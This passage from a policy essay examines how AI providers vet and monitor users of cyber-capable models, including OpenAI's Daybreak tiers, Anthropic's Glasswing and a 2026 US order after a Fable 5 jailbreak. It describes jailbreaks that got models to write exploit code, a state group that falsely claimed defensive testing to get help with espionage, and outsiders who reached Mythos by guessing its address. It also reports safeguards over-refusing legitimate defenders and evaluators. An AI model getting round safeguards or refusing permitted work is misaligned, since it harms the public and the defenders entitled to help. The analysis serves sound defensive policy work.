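Many people already break into computers for money. According to the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to make attackers faster and more efficient and let them work on a larger scale. A provider that wants to reduce this harm has to deal with a steady stream of ordinary criminals, whereas someone seeking a model's help with pathogens may never appear.

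Failing to catch one cybercriminal is much less serious than failing to catch someone who starts an epidemic, because the harm from a cyberattack is usually smaller and easier to repair. A company with good backups can restore its files, and a bank can refund a customer. Stolen medical records can't become secret again, but even that is very different from an epidemic, which keeps spreading after the attacker has been caught.

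The same skills are also very useful to defenders. When AISI tried several models on a copy of a real system, every one found problems worth fixing. OpenAI is telling the software's maintainers about the two previously unknown flaws that Astra found. A rule that stopped models from finding flaws would deprive defenders of this help.

### Could a cyberattack kill large numbers of people?

A cyberattack that shut down hospitals, electricity or water could kill people, which would make the harm more like that of a weapon. Evidence so far suggests such attacks can cause scattered deaths, but no known cyberattack has killed thousands.

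The best evidence concerns hospitals. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) estimates that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. Medicare mainly insures older people, so the total death toll was presumably higher. Hospitals under attack can usually send ambulances elsewhere and keep some services running using paper records. If a gang hit every hospital in a region at once, there might be nowhere nearby to send patients. ARTEX makes this more worrying because it mainly gives attackers the ability to hit many organisations at once.

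Power failures become much more dangerous the longer they last. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, an attack Western governments blame on Russian military intelligence. Engineers restored power within hours, partly by operating equipment by hand. When a winter storm hit Texas in February 2021, millions of homes lost power, many of them for days. Officials attributed 246 deaths to the storm, though the blackouts didn't cause all of them. To kill on that scale, an attacker would have to keep the power off for days in dangerous weather while engineers tried to restore it.

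In the best-known case involving a water system, an operator at a treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, in 2021 saw the setting for a corrosive chemical jump to a dangerous level and immediately reset it. The city's former manager later doubted that there had been an intruder. To poison a large population, an attacker would have to get past a plant's operators and safety equipment unnoticed, then do the same at other plants to reach other cities.

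AI could make it easier to break into critical infrastructure. Mythos Preview's success at Cooling Tower shows that a model can sometimes complete an attack on a simulated, undefended industrial system. Energy and healthcare companies are already among ARTEX's targets, and the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that Britain will face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. But the tests measure only whether a model can break in, and breaking into a power company is very different from causing a blackout that kills hundreds of people.

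Large financial losses are easier to imagine because they have already happened without AI. NotPetya, malicious software that Russia released against Ukraine in 2017, spread around the world and did an estimated $10 billion of damage, ten times the financial threshold in Anthropic's draft bill. A criminal gang using a model therefore seems more likely to cross that threshold than to kill dozens of people. The deaths shouldn't be ignored, but they don't yet justify treating every cyberattack as seriously as a pathogen.

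### Who would benefit from wider access?

If a model can find software flaws for both attackers and defenders, giving more people access to it could make computers safer or more vulnerable. Homeland Security Newswire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War* argues for giving access to as many defenders as possible, even if some criminals get it too. It compares this to open-source software and to paying people to report flaws, both of which make software safer even though they expose its weaknesses.

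In June 2026, the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't separate users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Defenders lost access without warning, while criminals could still connect their tools to other models.

The argument for restriction is that after a flaw is found, someone still has to write a fix, check that it doesn't break anything and install it on every affected machine. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that the most immediate problem may be that models are finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. A company has to deal with every flaw because an attacker needs only one that hasn't been fixed.

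The disagreement therefore depends mostly on how quickly people install fixes. Suppose criminals need 20 days to turn a newly announced flaw into a working attack, and a company takes 30 days to install the fix. The company is exposed for 10 days. If a model cuts the criminals' work to one day and the company still takes 30, it is exposed for 29 days. But if the company installs the fix within a day, it isn't exposed at all. Astra's perfect score at turning known flaws into attacks suggests that criminals' work is getting much faster, which is presumably why the NCSC tells organisations to fix flaws within hours rather than days.

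Some organisations can find and fix flaws much more easily than others. A large software company can use a model to find a flaw and send out a fix the same day. A small clinic may depend on an old machine that its manufacturer no longer updates. The NCSC advises replacing internet-facing systems like that or taking them offline. According to the FBI, ARTEX is especially good at finding systems that get little attention, including old services and the websites that companies run for their suppliers. Wider access to models could therefore make well-run companies safer while leaving everyone else more exposed.

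Defenders may not always need the most dangerous models. *When AI leaves the lab* describes British government teams using AI to look for flaws. The teams found that how they organised the work mattered more than which model they used. Many models slightly behind the best were about as good at scanning code. If so, restricting the strongest models hinders defenders less than it first appears, at least for this kind of work. But the same finding weakens the case for restriction, because criminals who organise their work well could also manage with a weaker model.

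Defenders benefit most if they get a new ability first, because they can then look for flaws and fix them before criminals have an equally good model. This is the idea behind programmes for vetted users such as OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing. The head start may be short, since AISI's work suggests that open-weight models are four to six months behind the best ones. Software companies can make good use of those months to fix their products, but their customers are not protected until they install the fixes.

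## Deciding who gets access

The third premise is that checking identities and watching use stops a meaningful share of would-be attackers. When a provider checks someone's identity, it usually has to decide whether to trust them before they have done anything suspicious. It needs to know three things:

- Is this a real person, and which one?
- Do they have a legitimate purpose?
- Will they keep to it?

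### What a passport scan can answer

The identity check that Anthropic introduced for some Claude users in April 2026 mainly verifies who the user is. Anthropic requires an original identity document and rejects photocopies, screenshots and digital driving licences, presumably because a thief can easily get a picture of somebody else's passport. The check usually takes less than five minutes. Users who fail can try again several times and then ask Anthropic to investigate.

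Someone who passes an identity check is probably the person named on the document, and Anthropic may also learn that a user is under 18, which its rules forbid. But it doesn't learn why the person wants to use Claude, and a criminal could pay somebody else to pass the check and then use that person's account.

Knowing who a user is makes it easier to check why they want access. The Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code for espionage in 2025 told Claude they were doing defensive security testing. If Anthropic had required them to name an employer, it could have contacted that employer. They might have set up a front company, but that takes more work and leaves more evidence than typing a false claim.

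Even someone with a good reason for access may misuse it later. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a US Army scientist who had worked on anthrax vaccines for years, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before any trial, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone wasn't enough to determine where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had a verified identity, a legitimate reason to work with anthrax and the government's permission to do so.

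### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, its best model for cybersecurity at the time. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that safeguards that blocked ambiguous requests, such as finding vulnerabilities in a piece of code, also hindered defenders. OpenAI therefore let individuals verify their identity to get fewer refusals, and security teams could ask to join an invitation-only programme with more permissive models.

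According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), applicants for basic verification photograph a government identity document, which the firm Persona processes. Anthropic also uses Persona. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI also considers "trust signals" such as device health, which roughly means whether the applicant's computer or phone appears secure. This might reveal that somebody has hijacked the device, but a careful criminal's own device can also be secure.

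OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how a model's answers depend on the user's level of access. When someone asked for a working attack on a published software flaw, the ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a tool to find affected versions. For a vetted user, GPT-5.5 wrote the attack but refused to try it on a live website. The specialized GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared the attack on the website and tested it locally. Nothing in the request showed that the user had permission to attack that site, so OpenAI was relying on its earlier approval of the customer and on being able to spot misuse afterwards.

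#### Blue and Red

In August 2026 OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. By then many defenders were complaining that the leading models refused too much of their work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The table shows the rules OpenAI had in place by November.

| Access | Who can get it | What they get |
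|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary users | General models with normal safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved adults and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models, but not on GPT-6 Astra |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations, with a few exceptions for individuals | Fewer refusals on more models, including Astra, and access to the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Daybreak Red with further approval | Organisations approved for this model | GPT-6 Cyber |

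Red access differs from Blue much more than Blue differs from ordinary access, at least for the most dangerous requests. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI describes an internal test of advanced requests, such as linking several flaws into one attack. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them for ordinary users and 2 per cent for Blue users. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red users can get, completed 95 per cent. One request was for a program that gets around a Mac's password protection and decrypts the browser's cookies, small files that can keep a user logged in to websites. GPT-5.6 Sol refused this request even for Blue users, while GPT-5.6-Cyber accepted it.

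A criminal who got into Blue with a forged document would therefore get little help with the most advanced attacks, if the test is representative. To get into Red, he would normally have to infiltrate an approved organisation or convince OpenAI that a fake one was real. OpenAI may ask applicants about their organisation, its security expertise and the work they want to do. It also considers whether they could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

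These checks verify that applicants have a legitimate purpose as well as who they are, but it's hard to say how well they work. OpenAI has announced how many defenders it hopes to admit and how often its models comply with their requests. It doesn't say in those announcements how many applicants it has rejected, or how many of those seemed to be criminals.

#### Keeping the account in the right hands

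A vetted account is worth stealing because the thief gets its privileges without passing any checks. OpenAI therefore requires individual members to log in with a physical security key. The key holds a secret code that nobody can copy to another device, so a thief can no longer get in just by tricking the owner into revealing a password. OpenAI announced that the requirement would take effect on 1 September 2026, though its help pages give existing members until 1 October.

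Members can't log in with a password or a code sent by text message. Someone who loses their keys has to use a recovery code and then wait 48 hours. If they lose their recovery codes too, they may lose the account permanently.

A security key prevents other people from stealing an account, but the owner can still misuse the account or hand the key to a friend. OpenAI forbids customers to resell or share Daybreak access. For GPT-6 Cyber, it also accepts automated requests only from approved internet addresses, which makes it harder to share access secretly.

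The verification process has also failed at least once. OpenAI found a technical fault in its checks for individual Blue users, which had presumably let in some people it hadn't properly checked. It removed access from the affected accounts and told their owners to apply again, but warned that they might not regain access.

### Anthropic's invited partners

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access to selected organisations rather than the public. Its Project Glasswing gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, which would have to meet its security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The newly invited organisations came from more than 15 countries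 and included power, water and healthcare organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

By choosing its partners, Anthropic largely determined what the model would be used for before anyone logged in. Microsoft, for example, has an obvious reason to look for flaws in Windows and would lose a great deal if an employee used the model for crime. Anthropic says the first partners found more than 10,000 serious security flaws in roughly their first two months.

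#### Why the companies disagreed

Anthropic and OpenAI both expected other models to have similar abilities soon, but they drew different conclusions. Anthropic feared that the abilities would spread to people who wouldn't use them safely, so it wanted the organisations behind the most important software to fix that software's flaws first.

OpenAI wanted to reach as many defenders as possible before attackers caught up. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it announced plans to give access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The company argued that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised clear, objective criteria such as identity checks. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, said that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful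 cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

The better approach depends partly on where the flaws are. Giving the model to a few large software companies helps everyone who installs their updates, but Microsoft can't fix a hospital's badly configured network. The hospital or its security contractor has to do that, and a programme for a few dozen software companies won't help them.

OpenAI's preference for objective criteria also has a drawback, since these criteria leave out the applicant's intentions, which matter most. A company can apply an identity check equally to everyone because the check doesn't require judging intentions. Judging them means deciding whether to believe what a small consultancy says it plans to do, and a large, well-known company is likely to be believed more readily than an honest newcomer.

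A programme that invites only organisations may still give access to as many people as one that admits individuals. If each of Glasswing's roughly 200 organisations let 50 employees use the model, about 10,000 people would have access, perhaps more than in a programme for thousands of individuals. The advantage of admitting organisations is that each employer can supervise its staff, knows what work it has given them and can dismiss those who misuse the model.

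The two companies' access policies have since become more similar. OpenAI now admits hardly any individuals to its most permissive tier and requires further approval for GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic quadrupled its invitations and in October started offering vetted security professionals three levels of access. Both companies seem to be settling on giving many users access to moderately dangerous abilities while limiting the most dangerous ones to a few.

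The case for narrow access is stronger in biology, where one dishonest person among 10,000 vetted users could do far more harm. Many legitimate users also work for universities or companies that can confirm what they do.

#### How outsiders got into Mythos

In April, Bloomberg reported that a small group had bypassed Anthropic's selection of partners and gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. The group used a private Discord channel to collect information about unreleased models. According to The Next Web, the group apparently guessed the model's web address from the way Anthropic had named others.

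Fortune (2026) adds that one member was a contractor for Anthropic, which helped the group get in. The group had also learned about Anthropic's naming habits from data that hackers stole from Mercor, a company that helps train AI models.

The evidence that outsiders used Mythos is fairly strong, because they gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Bloomberg also reported that they had used the model regularly but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through one of its vendors' systems.

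If the report is right, the group would have got in even if Anthropic had chosen its partners perfectly. The group didn't apply to Glasswing, so nobody assessed its purpose. Checks on customers are useful only if the company controls access just as carefully for its contractors and the systems they use.

### The order of 12 June 2026

In June 2026 the US government tried to restrict access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by nationality. Anthropic had released both on 9 June, and they share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against hacking and was open to the public, while the less restricted Mythos 5 was available only to a small number of Glasswing partners. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 10 June a well-known figure claimed on X to have defeated Fable's safeguards.

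At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department used its powers over exports. Stanciuc writes that, by several accounts, this was the first time it had applied them to specific AI models rather than to chips and other hardware.

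The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. It switched off both models for everyone, including the Americans the government had not tried to exclude.

#### What the government was worried about

Anthropic wrote that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter cited national security but gave no specifics. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent legal process. It also argued that no company could release a new model if a single narrow jailbreak were enough to force a recall.

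Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code.

Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in playing down the problem. But if its results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested Fable's safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

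#### How access came back

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites reports that there were about 100 of them.

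The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June. In a letter telling Anthropic that he was lifting the ban on Fable, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the company had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to a Financial Times report relayed by Engadget. Fable returned to users around the world on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic switched it off. Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 for its American and foreign partners when the government lifted the ban.

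Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards. It also promised to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a shared security standard for the industry. Its published commitments did not require it to check customers' nationality.

### Nationality as a stand-in for danger

Nationality is a very poor predictor of whether someone wants to kill people. Suppose that one person in a million would cause mass destruction, as Bostrom suggests, and that the proportion is the same in every country. Americans make up about 4 per cent of the world's population, so restricting access to Americans would exclude about 96 per cent of the dangerous people, though more than 300 dangerous Americans would still have access. The restriction would also exclude about 96 per cent of the harmless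 people, so a lottery that admitted one person in 25 would work equally well.

The restriction does better than a lottery only if foreigners are more dangerous than citizens. This is plausible for espionage, because intelligence agencies mostly employ their own countries' citizens. But foreign agencies are also unusually good at obtaining false documents or recruiting Americans, so a nationality check might not stop them for long. The check is even less useful against non-state actors. The group that wanted to wipe out humanity in the 1970s was based in Chicago, and Ivins was an American who worked for the government.

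The order cut off hospitals abroad as well as criminal gangs. It also covered foreigners who were helping to reduce the danger, including Anthropic's foreign engineers and British staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release.

Nationality was an especially poor test if the government was worried about a jailbreak, because a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal. The outcome supports this, since foreigners regained access to Fable once Anthropic had improved its safeguards and made its promises, without having to prove anything about themselves.

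Anthropic might not have been able to tell which users were American from an ordinary identity check, because its check accepts driving licences, which many foreigners living in the United States have. Even after verifying every user's identity, Anthropic might have had to cut off some people who were allowed to use the models in order to obey the order.

Companies may respond by asking more users for their nationality. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls for collecting this information. A provider that fears another sudden order has a good commercial reason to collect it, since it could then keep serving Americans. But it would be gathering more personal information without learning much more about who is dangerous.

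The government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), which was a more sensible request. Vetting can at least take account of what people do and why they need a model. Whether it works depends on who does the vetting and what they look for.

### Making identity checks compulsory

OpenAI and Anthropic introduced their identity checks voluntarily and could drop them. A company that keeps its checks may lose customers to one without them. A law requiring checks would remove that disadvantage, at least among the companies it covers.

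In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require cloud companies to verify the identities of foreign customers, collecting details such as names, addresses and means of payment. The companies would also have to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

The proposal rested on executive orders from 2021 and 2023. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. He left the 2021 order in place, which he had signed at the end of his first term, so the identity checks still had a legal basis. But they couldn't bind any company until the department finished the rule.

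The proposal was aimed at foreigners, but a cloud company would have to ask all its customers where they were from to find out which ones were foreign. The checks could help identify someone who rents computers to run an open-weight model. But they would make little difference to someone who asks a hosted chatbot about a pathogen, because that person doesn't need their own cloud account.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a much broader system in which governments would track advanced chips from the factory onwards, check who buys them and verify where they are after the sale. The aim is to let governments pause the training of dangerously powerful models, and the paper mentions a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> calculations for one training run. Someone who wants a model's help with a weapon needs only a tiny fraction of that computing power. The plan could keep some dangerous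 models from being built, but it wouldn't help a provider decide who should use the ones that already exist.

A law for model providers would address that problem more directly. It could require them to identify every user, but then hundreds of millions of people would have to hand over documents that don't show what they intend to do. How providers handle those documents is also a serious privacy question. The law could instead apply only to abilities like those in Daybreak Red, or to detailed help with dangerous pathogens. Far fewer people would then have to identify themselves, so it would be practical for providers to ask each person why they wanted the help and check the answer with an employer or university.

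The narrower law seems clearly better for stopping non-state actors, because it requires more evidence from the people who could do the most damage and places no burden on everyone else. The provider would still be relying on a customer's promise about how they will use the model, and can only check that promise by monitoring their use.

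## Watching what users do and reporting them

Someone who passes an identity check and gives a convincing reason for access can still misuse a model later, so providers also monitor how people use it. The rest of the third premise depends on whether providers can pick out a few dangerous users from millions of harmless ones, and on what they do about the people they find.

### From a request to a ban

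Anthropic has described most of the stages for Fable 5. It says that misuse classifiers, which are AI systems separate from Fable, check whether users' requests involve cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (using Claude's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier detects such a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user.

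Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It was no longer certain that this was enough, so Fable passes most requests about biology or chemistry to Opus 4.8. This restricts users much less than refusing the requests would, since a student who asks how viruses enter cells still gets a good answer. Someone with worse intentions gets no more help than Opus 4.8 would already have given them.

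The safeguards trigger in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, and Anthropic admits that they sometimes catch harmless requests. Someone who uses Fable to write letters may never notice them, but a microbiologist will trigger them often. They also interfere with legitimate testing. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, this happened every time.

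Anthropic also stores the requests and answers for at least 30 days, including when customers reach Fable through another company's cloud. It does this to catch misuse spread over many requests, such as an espionage or extortion campaign, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026). Automated systems do most of the checking. Employees can't read the stored conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when the automated systems flag something. A log that the reviewers can't alter records each access.

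The 30-day rule affected organisations that had arranged for Anthropic to keep none of their conversations. Anthropic already kept conversations from personal accounts, so the rule adds little protection against a lone amateur with an ordinary subscription. It adds more against someone who works through a company's account. Under the rule, a year-long project would leave only its latest month in storage, unless earlier activity had already been flagged.

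Many business customers objected, and Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* notes that OpenAI and other rivals still offered to keep no data. Anthropic responded with a system that stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. Anthropic's *Covered Models* (2026) adds that some customers may use Fable for internal applications with no retention until they can move to this system. The classifiers still examine these customers' requests as they arrive, but Anthropic can't search the requests later for patterns.

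When reviewers find a violation, they can ban the user or, in rare cases, call the police. Calling the police on a harmless user does more damage than banning one, so a company should require more evidence before doing it.

### A hundred attackers among 100 million users

Suppose a service has 100 million users and 100 of them want to cause mass harm, in line with Bostrom's guess of one person in a million. An automatic detector flags 99 per cent of the dangerous users and 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. Human reviewers then examine everyone it flags, and remain suspicious of 95 per cent of the dangerous people and 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

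| | Dangerous users | Harmless users |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 99,999,900 |
| Flagged by the detector | 99 | about 100,000 |
| Still under suspicion after review | about 94 | about 1,000 |

Although the detector has a tiny error rate, only about one in a thousand of the people it flags is dangerous, because harmless users outnumber dangerous ones by a million to one. Among the people still suspected after review, about one in twelve is dangerous.

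All of these inputs are assumptions. The result depends especially on the number of dangerous users, which nobody knows. If there were ten instead of 100, reviewers would do the same work to find about nine of them, still among 1,000 harmless people. The calculation also assumes that reviewers are equally good at clearing all harmless users, but they may be more likely to misjudge someone the detector has already misjudged, such as a novelist writing about a plague.

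Monitoring can still be useful with false alarms on this scale. If reviewers spent ten minutes on each of the 100,000 flagged accounts, they would need about 17,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work for eight people, which a large company can afford. But it would be wrong to ban 100,000 people because a detector flagged them, and much worse to send the police to their homes. Answering them with a weaker model while someone investigates does far less harm.

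Flags are more likely to be right if the company concentrates on a smaller, higher-risk group. Suppose 100,000 users ask for detailed help with dangerous pathogens, and 50 of the 100 dangerous people are among them. The same detector would flag about 50 dangerous people and 100 harmless ones, so a third of its flags would be right. It would probably make more mistakes in this group, because a vaccine researcher's questions resemble an attacker's much more than a cook's do. If it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the harmless people instead of 0.1 per cent, about one flag in twenty would be right, which is still far better than one in a thousand. But the company would miss the 50 dangerous people who never asked about pathogens.

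### Counting messages instead of people

In the example, the detector judges each person once, but a classifier usually judges each exchange. If every user sends 1,000 messages a year and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless messages, it will raise about 100 million false alarms a year. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take more than 8,000 people. If the errors fell at random, 63 per cent of harmless users would have at least one message flagged during the year. To wrongly flag only 0.1 per cent of harmless users, the classifier would have to wrongly flag only about one harmless message in a million.

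Dangerous users who send many dangerous messages also give the classifier more chances to catch them. If someone sends ten such messages and the classifier catches half of messages like these, the chance that it misses all ten is about one in a thousand. This assumes that the misses are independent, but a classifier that misclassifies one message may well misclassify the others for the same reason.

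False alarms happen repeatedly to people whose honest work looks suspicious, such as microbiologists and security engineers. If a provider reviewed only accounts with, say, five flags, it would still pick out many of these specialists while sparing almost everyone else. Verifying where someone works is very useful here, because their employer can explain a pattern that would otherwise look alarming.

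Accuracy figures can therefore look very different depending on whether they are measured per message, per session or per person. Anthropic's figure is per session. If the safeguards triggered at random in exactly 5 per cent of sessions, someone who used Fable for 50 sessions would have a 92 per cent chance of encountering them at least once.

### What the companies have published

The best published results for Fable's classifiers come from tests using requests the testers knew were harmful. An outside partner of Anthropic sent the model single requests for help with cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known techniques for defeating safeguards, and it complied with none of them. Outsiders paid by Anthropic also spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards in general, and didn't find one. Still, people can sometimes bypass safeguards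 like these, and Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test.

Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It aims to make them so slow and expensive that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. This approach makes more sense for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. A criminal gang has to get past the safeguards repeatedly to attack many companies, while someone stuck on one step in making a pathogen may need only a single good answer.

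None of these results can replace the invented 99 per cent in the table, because real attackers may behave differently from testers. The 99 per cent that Anthropic reported for its retrained classifier can't replace it either, because that figure covers a single technique. The 5 per cent figure for sessions can't replace the invented false-positive rate, because it includes both correct triggers and mistakes.

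The number of bans is even less informative. Anthropic (2026) banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a day, and almost none of them can have belonged to people planning a massacre. The company bans people for breaking any of its rules, including those about which countries may use Claude, and one person can open many accounts.

According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* (2026), the company sent 126,597 reports in the same six months to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house. This shows a company can report misuse to outsiders on a large scale. But child abuse images are illegal in themselves, and software can recognise known ones. A question about a virus isn't illegal, and its danger depends on how the person intends to use the answer.

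Case studies are better evidence that monitoring finds people who are trying to hide. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) describes accounts that OpenAI banned for romance scams, for impersonating law firms and American officials, and for a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a group of apparently pro-Beijing accounts that asked ChatGPT for insults to post about a dissident. The model refused to write personal attacks on him. Both companies have also caught hackers.

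Most of these people used the model heavily, often as part of an organised operation, so they left plenty of evidence. Someone who asks a handful of questions about a pathogen leaves much less. Companies can also publish only the cases they detect, and they choose which of those to publish.

### Why nobody can count the misses

In a company's records, a dangerous request that the classifier missed looks the same as a harmless one. Anthropic's 11.4 million banned accounts could therefore be nearly all of those that broke its rules or only a tenth of them. A company usually learns about a miss only from outside, when the police, a victim or a journalist connects an attack to one of its accounts, as with the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account.

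Mass-casualty attacks are too rare to provide even this kind of evidence. If one such attack happened every hundred years on average without monitoring, there would be about a 90 per cent chance of ten years without an attack even if monitoring did nothing. Those ten years would therefore not show that a company's monitoring works or that the danger was imaginary.

Companies could estimate how much misuse they miss by asking testers to pose as attackers on ordinary accounts and counting how many of them the monitoring team finds. This would test the whole system, including the reviewers, though the result would depend on how well the testers imitated real attackers.

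They could also estimate how many dangerous accounts they miss by comparing the results of two detection systems. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking the fish from one catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in another. Suppose one system finds 60 dangerous accounts and another finds 50, with 30 accounts on both lists. If the systems work independently, the estimated total is 60 × 50 ÷ 30, or 100 accounts. Together they have found 80, so they have missed about 20. The true total is probably higher, because someone who hides well from one system is likely to hide well from the other. Even so, outsiders would learn much more about premise 3 from such an estimate than from a count of bans.

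### When to tell the police

A company that bans someone for threatening violence has to decide separately whether to tell the police. A report may bring armed officers to the person's door, while a ban only takes away one service. But a ban alone leaves a dangerous person free to continue elsewhere, and the company can no longer see what they are planning.

A company deciding whether to report a user can consider how certain the threat is, how severe the harm would be and how soon it might happen. Severity can make up for a lack of certainty. A 1 per cent chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people means ten expected deaths, which is far worse than a 50 per cent chance of a fist fight. In the example with 100 million users, only about one in twelve of the people still under suspicion after review was dangerous. That is much too little evidence to lock anyone up, but it could justify a careful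 police inquiry if the suspected plan was to start an epidemic.

Imminence matters because an imminent threat leaves no time for gentler measures. OpenAI's requirement that a risk be both imminent and credible works reasonably well for shootings but badly for biological weapons. Someone who spends a year trying to grow a pathogen isn't an imminent danger for most of that year, and once they are, it may be too late to stop them. For threats this severe, credible evidence of preparation should be enough to justify a report, even if an attack seems months away.

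According to O'Leary, OpenAI has since loosened its criteria so that they can cover users who never mention the target, means or timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts also help OpenAI assess difficult cases.

There are good reasons to be careful about reporting more people. According to SeekYourSounds, OpenAI says unnecessary reports can cause distress, for instance when police turn up at a user's home. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* quotes Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, who says current technology can't reliably tell a novelist or a scientist from somebody planning a real crime. He thinks only patterns across several sessions can reveal a credible threat.

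Chinmayi Sharma, a professor at Fordham University, contrasts AI companies with therapists, who may have a legal duty to warn people their patients threaten. Therapists are licensed, trained to assess threats and bound by strict standards, she says, and AI companies are not. OpenAI's use of outside experts partly addresses her concern about training, but not her concern about accountability. Sharma also warns that biased software could flag minority groups more often.

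A company can sometimes report a user's behavior to someone other than the police. OpenAI may notify parents who have linked their account to a teenager's if it detects signs that the teenager is in acute distress. Some people propose an independent body to assess threats before they reach the police. It could apply the same standard to every company, and perhaps notice that several providers had banned the same person.

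OpenAI follows a different rule when the police ask it for a user's data. It hands the data over only in response to a valid legal demand, or if it believes in good faith that there is an emergency that risks death or serious injury, according to OpenAI (2026). Governments made 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. Requesting data helps only if the police already suspect someone, and they could not have suspected anyone based on conversations that only OpenAI had seen.

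### The dispute over Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home, according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself.

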